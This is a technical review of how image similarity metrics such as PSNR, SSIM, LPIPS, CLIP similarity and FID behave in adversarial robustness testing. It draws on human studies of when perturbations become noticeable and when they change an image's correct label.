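M is the largest possible pixel value, which is 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. If every value changes by the full budget ε, the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(1/ε). The PSNR is then about 30 dB at 8/255, 24 dB at 16/255 and 18 dB at 32/255, so each doubling of ε lowers it by about 6 dB. These are the lowest PSNRs possible under each L∞ budget. If half the pixel values changed by 8/255 and the other half by 4/255, the PSNR would be about 32 dB.

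PSNR adds no information beyond the L2 size and the image dimensions, and it misses the same visual differences. Raising every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 gives a PSNR of 30 dB, and so does randomly raising or lowering each value by 8 steps, although the first change makes the picture slightly lighter and the second makes it grainy.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give its usual form for two grey images x and y:

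SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is an image's mean pixel value, σ is its standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is positive when the two images tend to be light and dark in the same places. The first factor compares brightness, and the second combines contrast and pattern. The constants, which are C₁ = 0.01² and C₂ = 0.03² on the 0-to-1 scale, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. Programs usually apply the formula to small patches and average the results, and for colour images they also average over the three channels.

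SSIM separates the two changes that PSNR could not. In a patch with a mean of 0.5, brightening every value by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. The effect of random changes depends on how much the patch already varies. If the changes are unrelated to the picture and leave its mean alone, the formula gives:

| Patch | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
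| Smooth (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The same noise lowers the SSIM of a picture of open sky far more than that of a picture of foliage, while the PSNR is identical for both.

Hameed and György show that perturbations with nearly equal norms can differ greatly in how much they affect an image's legibility. They altered an MNIST 3 in two ways, with L2 norms of 2.69 and 2.67 and L∞ norms of 1.0 and 0.99. Both versions have a PSNR of about 20 dB. One is nearly unrecognisable and has an SSIM of 0.39, while a person can still easily read the other, which has an SSIM of 0.58.

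SSIM compares pixels at the same position, so it handles rotations and shifts badly. Averaging over patches also hides local damage. An attack that wrecked the patches covering 2% of a picture and left the rest alone could still leave the SSIM at 0.98, even if that 2% contained the labeled object.

### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal features that a pretrained image classifier computes for two images. Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower values mean more similar images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and reports that such features agree with human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM.

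Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, describe the calculation. The program runs both images through the network and reads the features at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of features to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

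LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗᵢⱼ − a′ₗᵢⱼ)‖₂²

Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, aₗᵢⱼ and a′ₗᵢⱼ are the scaled features at position (i, j), and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights wₗ come from fitting the metric to people's judgments of which of two distorted images is closer to an original.

LPIPS scales the features at each position to unit length, so it ignores any change that strengthens or weakens them all equally. The standard version also leaves out the raw pixel values and uses only the last layer at each resolution. LPIPS values depend on the network, usually AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, so values from different networks should not be compared, and a value reported without naming the network is hard to use.

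### CLIP similarity

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which its developers trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use the cosine of the angle between two image vectors as a similarity score. If φ(x) is the vector for image x, then

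sim(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖₂ ‖φ(x′)‖₂)

CLIP similarity can range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two images' vectors point the same way. Because each vector summarises a whole picture, the score mostly reflects content. Two different photographs of the same breed of dog may score high, so the score is a poor check on whether an attack has preserved the details of a particular seed image.

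Two images can have a high similarity score without showing the same thing. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it to maximise its CLIP similarity to a photograph. The result was noise with no recognisable subject.

### Comparing whole sets: the Inception Score and FID

Both set-level metrics come from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), and both use Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) proposed the Inception Score:

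IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

For each image x, Inception gives a probability p(y|x) to every label y, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over the set. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The score is therefore high when Inception is confident about each image but gives different images different labels. With ten labels, the score ranges from 1, when every image receives the same probabilities, to 10, when Inception is completely confident about every image and assigns each label equally often.

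The Inception Score's formula includes no real images, as *How good is my GAN?* (2018) points out, so it cannot show whether a set resembles them. The paper also notes that small changes in Inception's weights can change the score considerably. The score also ignores variety within a label. Ten images with ten different labels, each copied a thousand times, would still score 10 if Inception classified every image with complete confidence. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) lists such repetition among the score's known failures. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) objects that using one number for both quality and diversity hides any trade-off between them, and that Inception's confidence means little for MNIST digits. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, conclude that the score gives no useful guidance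 for comparing generative models.

The Inception Score has a further problem with adversarial images, because it rises with the classifier's confidence whether or not the label is right. An attack that made Inception confidently mislabel every image could leave the score high, so the score seems close to useless for testing robustness.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), does use real images. It takes a list of features from inside Inception for every image, then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features in the real set (r) and the altered set (a):

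FID = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖₂² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the altered ones a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, the FID would be 9 + 16 = 25.

FID does not match each altered image to its seed, so it cannot detect that an image has drifted from its original. It also compares only the means and covariances of the two sets, so it misses any other differences between them. The usual version has 2,048 features, which gives each covariance matrix about 2.1 million separate entries. A few hundred images are too few to determine these, and small sets tend to give values that are too high. When ε is 0, FID is 0 if the seeds themselves serve as the real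 images, but above 0 if the tester uses fresh photographs, because two samples of photographs always differ slightly.

### How similarity falls as the budget grows

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured LPIPS and SSIM at three budgets for *RAID*, a public collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They built it from 19,200 AI-generated pictures and 4,800 real ones, all 256×256 pixels, using attacks designed to fool seven detectors at once. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets, next to the PSNR floor from the formula above.

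| L∞ budget | Lowest possible PSNR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 0.09 (0.07) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| 16/255 | 24 dB | 0.24 (0.13) | 0.63 (0.12) |
| 32/255 | 18 dB | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.47 (0.13) |

SSIM fell by 0.22 with the first doubling of the budget and by 0.16 with the second. LPIPS rose by about the same amount each time. Scores vary widely between images at the same budget. At 8/255, an image two standard deviations above the mean has an LPIPS of 0.23, about the average for 16/255. A tester who needs a minimum level of similarity therefore has to check each image rather than rely on the average for the budget.

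Larger perturbation limits made the attack only a little more effective. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 images, Eddoubi and colleagues found that the attack reduced the detectors' AUROC by an average of 65% at 8/255, 79% at 16/255 and 87% at 32/255. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Random noise within the same limits reduced AUROC by only 10% to 16%, so a loss of similarity does not by itself produce many errors.

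Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, report somewhat higher similarity at 8/255. They attacked models that answer questions about pictures, and they changed the models' confidence while keeping the answers the same. They also measured two harmless changes for comparison:

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
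|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack and the crop changed the images by about the same amount as measured by LPIPS, but the crop scored much worse on SSIM because it shifted the content out of alignment with the original. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but do not claim that it is invisible. Their averages also include some badly altered images, with an LPIPS as high as 0.385 and an SSIM as low as 0.666.

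RAID's averages at this budget were 0.09 and 0.85. The two studies used different pictures and attacks, and either could account for the gap.

### The same budget can give different similarity

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, compared several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All of them repeat a signed gradient step. MI-FGSM also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, DIM applies a random transformation to the image before computing each gradient, and TI-DIM also smooths the gradient. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the average SSIM was 0.59 for DIM, 0.69 for MI-FGSM and 0.73 for TI-DIM. At 8/255, the three averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

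Comparing attacks at equal ε can also be unfair, since one may succeed more often simply because it changes more pixels. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at similarity for equal success rates. They also built modified attacks that add a reward for SSIM to the usual loss. The weight on this reward rises when SSIM is below a chosen target and falls when it is above. All the attacks used other networks to make the images, and the success rates below are for a ResNet-101 classifier:

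| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 92.2% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| MI-FGSM with SSIM reward | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| DIM, 8/255 | 91.1% | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| DIM with SSIM reward | 92.3% | 0.97 | 0.13 |

Much of the distortion was evidently unnecessary. For DIM, the reward also halved LPIPS, which the attack did not optimise, so the gain in similarity is probably real. For MI-FGSM, SSIM rose sharply but LPIPS hardly improved, and the modified attack has a better SSIM than plain DIM but a worse LPIPS. An attack's score on a similarity metric it optimises is weak evidence of similarity, so testers should measure the images with a different metric.

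SSIM and LPIPS can disagree widely even at a small perturbation budget. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested two attacks on detectors that pass a picture through an image generator's autoencoder and label it as AI-generated if it comes back almost unchanged. The latent attack moves the picture's latent vector as far as possible from its original position. The reconstruction attack maximises the LPIPS distance between the picture and its reconstruction. At a budget of 3/255, both attacks reduced detection to about the level of guessing and left SSIM near 0.96, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for the latent attack and 0.38 for the reconstruction attack.

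The PSNR at 3/255 cannot be lower than 38.6 dB, so these images are very close to their originals by pixel error. Yet their LPIPS values are about the same as those of RAID's images at 16/255 and 32/255. Different pictures and LPIPS versions may explain part of this. The second attack's objective probably matters more, because a perturbation that increases one LPIPS distance is likely to disturb the features used to compute every LPIPS distance. In the same experiment, JPEG-compressed images had lower LPIPS values than the attacked images, despite what Demchenko and colleagues call significant artifacts.

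### Attacks on the metrics themselves

LPIPS and CLIP similarity are computed with neural networks, so adversarial perturbations can distort them too. Using 30 photographs, Kettunen and colleagues altered images so that LPIPS scored similar-looking pairs as different and different-looking pairs as similar.

Researchers tested LPIPS by looking for images that have a small LPIPS distance from a photograph but look quite different to people. They added slight noise to the photograph and recorded the LPIPS distance between the noisy copy and the original. They then moved the original photograph's pixel values towards those of an unrelated picture for as long as the LPIPS distance from the original did not exceed the recorded one. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the final images were on average 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy, and some looked very different from the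 original.

The next experiment kept the L2 change small and maximised LPIPS distance. The altered photographs still looked almost the same as the originals, but their average LPIPS distance from them was 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) ran a similar attack with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. Nearly all of their ImageNet test images ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5, a level that earlier work had treated as visibly different. RAID's images averaged only 0.40, even though its limit was two and a half times as large.

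An ordinary attack on a classifier does not target the similarity metric, so these experiments do not show that LPIPS is usually this inaccurate. They matter most when a test generator includes LPIPS in its objective or uses it to decide which images to keep, because a long search will then tend to find the metric's errors as well as the classifier's.

### Robust replacements and what they cost

E-LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues' replacement for LPIPS, averages LPIPS over many random versions of the two images. Each version applies the same random shift, flip, recolouring, brightness change and reduction in size to both images. E-LPIPS also compares every layer, including the pixels, and switches off 1% of the network's units at random. Kettunen and colleagues repeated their attacks with full knowledge of these defences. In the first attack, the image could move only 3.0 times as far as the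 noisy copy, compared with 16.2 times with LPIPS. In the second, the distance reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times with LPIPS.

Kettunen and colleagues' metric, E-LPIPS, predicted people's choices about as well as LPIPS did, so its main drawback is computing time. One evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS, but they recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance, which takes more than 300 times as long as LPIPS.

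Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that this defence will last, because researchers have broken similar random ensembles in classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues, who had anticipated this comparison, argue that an attacker can fool a classifier by changing only its output, but must change features throughout the network to fool the metric. Their argument is plausible, but their own attacks on their metric are not enough to confirm it.

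Ghazanfari and colleagues made R-LPIPS by refitting the feature weights of LPIPS on adversarially altered images. Their attack with a limit of 0.05 no longer produced large distances, even when they aimed it at the new metric. On unattacked images, R-LPIPS predicted people's choices about as well as LPIPS for five of six kinds of distortion. For traditional distortions, such as noise and blur, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.9%, which is a drawback for robustness testing, where noise is the usual distortion. When PGD altered one of the two candidate images by up to 8/255, the change in accuracy from LPIPS to R-LPIPS ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.2.

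*Robust CLIP.* Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on images with perturbations of up to 4/255. One method, FARE, trains the network to give each altered image a vector close to the one the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. The other, TeCoA, trains it to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly. The team then tested many metrics on picking which of two images people had judged closer to a reference image. The attack could change the reference by up to 4/255. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the attacker can reverse almost any choice. The NIGHTS dataset contains high-resolution synthetic pictures that differ in things like pose and shape, and the BAPPS dataset contains small patches of photographs with distortions.

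| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, three networks tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, the most robust earlier metric | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
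| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here accuracy rose. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses fragile features that mean little to people. The results are much less encouraging for BAPPS, whose distorted patches are closer to the images that someone testing pixel perturbations has to compare. Even the best metric in the table was right only 27% of the time on these patches under attack.

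The robust networks, however, classify ordinary images less accurately than the original CLIP. TeCoA gives a more robust metric than FARE but transfers less well to other tasks. Croce and colleagues used the metrics to recognise explicit images by finding the most similar labelled example. The FARE version correctly passed 88.6% of harmless images, the TeCoA version 74.2% and the original CLIP 89.4%. Further tuning on NIGHTS made the FARE version more robust on that dataset but reduced the share of harmless images it passed to 78.4%.

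Testers who use any of these replacements also cannot compare their results directly with published LPIPS values. For images from an ordinary attack on a classifier, it is probably enough to report standard LPIPS and SSIM and look closely at images on which the two disagree. A robust metric is worth these drawbacks mainly when the search for test images uses the metric itself.

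## When people notice the change, and when the right label changes

People can't see a small enough change to an image. As the change grows, they begin to notice it, and at some larger size the original label usually stops being right. A picture of a cat with visible noise is still a fair test of a model, because the right answer is still "cat". Once people no longer see a cat in the picture, a different output from the model is not an error.

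The right label can change before people notice that the picture was altered. In a small, blurred picture, a slight change can produce a convincing image of something else, and a person who never saw the seed image may not suspect an alteration.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give each threshold its own condition. Let P(y | x) be the share of people who give image x the label y, and let R(x) be a person's rating of how altered x looks. For a seed x and an altered image x′:

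- The label holds if the most common answer is the same for both images, so that the y with the highest P(y | x′) is also the y with the highest P(y | x).
- The change goes unnoticed if the average R for altered images is within a tolerance Δ of the average R for unaltered images from the same source.

Their definition of an adversarial example requires that people don't notice the change and that the right label stays the same, because they study attackers who want to avoid notice. A tester who only needs the right label to stay the same can drop the first condition, which fits Goodfellow's view that a visibly noisy image can still be valid. Both conditions are averages over people, so no single value of ε marks either threshold for every viewer and every picture.

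### Spotting the alteration

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) report an online survey in which 330 people judged whether 224×224-pixel photographs of birds were altered. Each person saw 50 images, which were ten photographs in five versions each, the original and four copies attacked at L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

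People almost always missed the changes at 1/255 and did poorly at 2/255. They spotted the changes more often than not at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. For these photographs, people therefore answer correctly half the time at a perturbation size between 2/255 and 4/255.

Forty of the 50 images were altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have caught every attack. This can't explain the high detection rate at 8/255, because participants missed nearly every attack at 1/255. But the conditions made detection easier. Participants knew that some images were altered, had seen an example at 8/255 beside a clean photograph, and saw the same bird in several versions. Someone who glances at a picture without expecting an attack would probably miss more.

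An ordinary classifier fails long before people notice anything. On the same set of bird photographs, Redgrave and Czajka measured the accuracy of a ResNet50 under AutoAttack. They also tested a version that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images so that the model learns to resist them:

| L∞ budget | Ordinary ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
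| 0 | 73.7% | 34.6% |
| 1/255 | 0.2% | 27.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 4.6% |

Testing the ordinary model doesn't require visible changes. The adversarially trained model loses 30 percentage points of accuracy in total, 18 of them between perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 8/255, where people start to notice the change. Testing a robust model therefore tends to push testers towards visible perturbations.

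Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. This is reasonable if a human operator looks at the images and could intervene, but whether people notice the change doesn't affect whether the model should have recognised the bird.

### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks recolour a picture or redraw it with an image generator, without using a pixel norm to limit the size of the change. Their designers often describe the results as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER, a study protocol with software, to test such claims. They applied it to six attacks, with 346 participants in total.

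Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one image at a time, without the seed beside it. Before starting, they had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. All the attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. Three of them use diffusion models, which generate images from noise step by step.

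| Attack | Method | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions with realistic colours | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
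| ACA | diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 rating points. No attack came close to meeting it, and even for AdvPP the gap between altered and unaltered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies also rated the real photographs lower and took longer over the task, so subtle alterations seem to have made them suspicious of all the images.

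The paper concludes that attacks that succeed more often against the model are not harder for people to notice. Its figures suggest that they even tended to be easier to notice, with Natural Color Fool and AdvPP at opposite ends on both measures. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, though, and DiffAttack succeeded more often than cAdv while looking less altered.

### Whether similarity metrics predict what people notice

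One SCOOTER study costs about $293, so testers would save money if a metric could replace human raters. Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings of individual images with the scores from 15 metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, that measure an altered image against its seed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric orders the images as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

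The most consistent metric was TOPIQ, a neural-network measure of image quality. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, between 0.09 and 0.14 for ACA, Natural Color Fool and AdvPP, and slightly negative for cAdv. Other metrics did better on two attacks, but their correlations were still weak. PSNR reached 0.15 for Natural Color Fool, and PieAPP reached 0.17 for cAdv.

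These low figures are partly due to the small number of ratings per image, which weakens any correlation. ACA averaged only about two ratings per image. But AdvPP averaged about ten, and TOPIQ's correlation there was still only 0.10, so there must be another cause as well.

The raters also never saw the seed images. They judged whether a picture looked tampered with, while a metric such as SSIM measures how far the picture is from its seed. ACA's images, for example, only vaguely resemble their seeds, yet people found them less suspicious than Natural Color Fool's recoloured images. SCOOTER is therefore strong evidence that the usual metrics do not predict whether people will notice an alteration, but weaker evidence about whether those metrics measure resemblance.

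Metrics that score whole sets of images ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order of human judgments. On a variant of FID that uses features from a newer network, Natural Color Fool got the best score, 147, though people found its images the most obviously altered, and AdvPP got the worst, 1,865, though people found its images the least obviously altered. Set size may explain much of this, because small sets tend to get FID values that are too high, and the success rates imply about 2,700 successful images for Natural Color Fool but 241 for AdvPP. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of images.

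Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images for about $5 per attack. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. GPT-4o was useful for rejecting crude attacks, but it was least reliable on ACA and AdvPP, which people also found hardest to detect.

### When the label stops being right

An obvious alteration can leave an image's correct label unchanged and easy to recognize. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on photographs covered by clearly visible geometric masks. The mask configuration was among the most damaging to some of the models in the study. With ten labels to choose from and no time limit, the participants averaged more than 93% correct at every level of difficulty.

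The label threshold determines what a test result means. A standard test compares the model's answer with the seed's label, whatever the altered image now shows:

| Model's answer | People still give the seed's label | People now give a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed's label | right, counted as right | wrong, counted as right |
| Another label | wrong, counted as wrong | possibly right, counted as wrong |

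As long as the label holds, the test counts every answer correctly. Beyond that point it can go wrong in both directions.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined whether closeness in a norm is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if every pair of images that look alike is close, and sufficient if every close pair looks alike.

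Two images can look alike even when the L2 or L∞ distance between them is large, as happens after a slight rotation or shift. In two such examples on 32×32 images, the L2 distance was at least 15.8 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, far above any usual perturbation budget.

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, to show that closeness is not sufficient either. Each study used a different norm, including L0, which counts the pixels that changed. One group of participants labelled unaltered images. Another labelled images that fooled a classifier but were meant to stay readable, and a third labelled images meant to mislead people as well. The last two groups saw changes of about the same size. For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand to make the misleading versions. For the other norms, the team used the same attack algorithm to make both kinds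 of image, steering it towards high SSIM for the readable ones and low SSIM for the misleading ones.

| Norm and size of change | Images | Unaltered | Meant to stay readable | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the original label. At the same distance from the seed, people gave the original label for nearly all the digits in one set and almost none in the other, and they were almost as confident about the misleading digits as about the originals. A tester cannot tell from a norm limit alone which kind of image an attack will produce.

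The CIFAR-10 perturbation limits in these studies are large. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. At the L∞ limit of 0.1, people's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even on images meant to stay readable. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also stress that an attack won't necessarily produce misleading images just because the limit permits them.

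Replacing the norm with SSIM does not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues made two pictures of different animals that had an SSIM of 0.89 with each other, while adding random noise to one of them gave a picture with an SSIM of only 0.77 with its original. When they swapped one actor's face for another's, the SSIM was 0.95. Requiring both a small norm and a high SSIM would reject even more harmless rotations and might still accept a swapped face.

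### CIFAR-10 at the standard budget

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether ordinary attacks at an ordinary budget, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, change the right label. Their best model classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team labelled all of these misclassified attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, as did GPT-4. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

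The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the model's apparent errors and 7% of the whole test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. They call the rest ambiguous, because no object was clear. Testers have more reason to worry about the deceptive images, because a careless tester would count the model's answer as a failure when it is arguably correct.

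Excluding the 727 images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only favour the model, because the team checked only the images it got wrong. The 7,371 images counted as correct may also include errors, where the attack changed the right label but the model still gave the old one.

The same gap in the data affects the estimate of human accuracy. On average, the people matched the original label on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images they saw, or 64%. To get a figure for the full set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right on all 7,371 images they were not shown:

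(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The estimate is an upper limit, and they label it as one. People would surely get a few of the unseen images wrong, since participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues identified only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If the raters had gotten 3% of the 7,371 images wrong, the estimate would drop to about 88%.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors either. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they labeled between 85% and 89% of the unaltered ones correctly. About a third of the 954 estimated errors would then have happened anyway. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to make out even when unaltered, so the 727 invalid images probably also include some that were unclear before the attack.

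The result also depends on the attacked model, which in this case had undergone adversarial training on hundreds of millions of images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacks mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. A likely reason is that a robust network does not respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack has to change the features that people use too. Earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary networks misled people mainly when they saw the images only briefly. The 28% share should therefore not be applied to an ordinary classifier, where most errors at 8/255 are probably real ones.

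Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from the same team are a small basis for a general claim, and they put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add to the evidence. They also fitted curves to the accuracy of many models of different sizes and extrapolated to unlimited computing power and perfect training data. The curves level off near 90%, close to the human estimate, which they take as support. This agreement is suggestive, but the human estimate is an upper limit and the 90% figure is a long extrapolation.

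*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some later support, from a defence for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels. An earlier attack had reduced the defended model's accuracy to nearly zero, but with perturbations well above the stated limit of 8/255. With the limit properly enforced, accuracy stayed above 20%. When a lecture audience saw images from the corrected attack and a short list of possible labels, they agreed with the attack's target label. This evidence is informal, and a short list makes agreement more likely than a free choice would. It is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result, which also involved a model built to be robust.

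### When the model should have changed its answer

The remaining kind of miscount occurs when the label changes and the model's answer does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study images of this kind. They call an ordinary adversarial example a sensitivity example, because the model reacts to a change that it should ignore. In an invariance example, the model ignores a change that it should react to. If f(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the label that people give, an altered image x′ within ε of a correctly classified seed x is

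- a sensitivity example if f(x′) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that c(x′) = c(x);
- an invariance example if f(x′) = f(x) although c(x′) ≠ c(x), and people can still give x′ a label.

Training against one kind of error can cause the other. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people give a seed image a new label. Because norms do not match human perception, some larger changes may leave the label the same. A model robust only up to ε* can still be fooled by these larger changes, while one robust beyond ε* must give the old label to some images whose right label has changed. In Goodfellow's MNIST example, the noise that left a 4 readable was larger in L2 than the distance between a 4 and a 9, so any L2 radius that includes the noise also includes the change to a 9.

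A distance that matched human labels perfectly would remove this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, anyone could classify an image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

They tested the idea on MNIST. For each seed, a program found the image of a different digit that was closest to the seed after a small rotation or shift, and based the alteration on it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

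| L∞ limit | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

This weakens the case for treating an L∞ limit of 0.3 as safe for digits. Goodfellow based his argument on the distances between normal digits, but an attack doesn't have to produce a normal digit. Presumably, fading one stroke and adding a faint grey one is enough to make people read a different number.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to several models. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed in none. These figures rest on a few dozen images, and even the undefended network usually disagreed with people. But across a range of models, those trained on larger perturbations agreed with people less often. Even models trained at limits below 0.1 agreed less often than undefended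 ones.

One of the models was proven to keep the same answer on at least 87% of the MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof. It matched the label people gave the changed images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%), and only 12% of the time on the hand-made images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, which is a mistake on the many images where the right label has changed.

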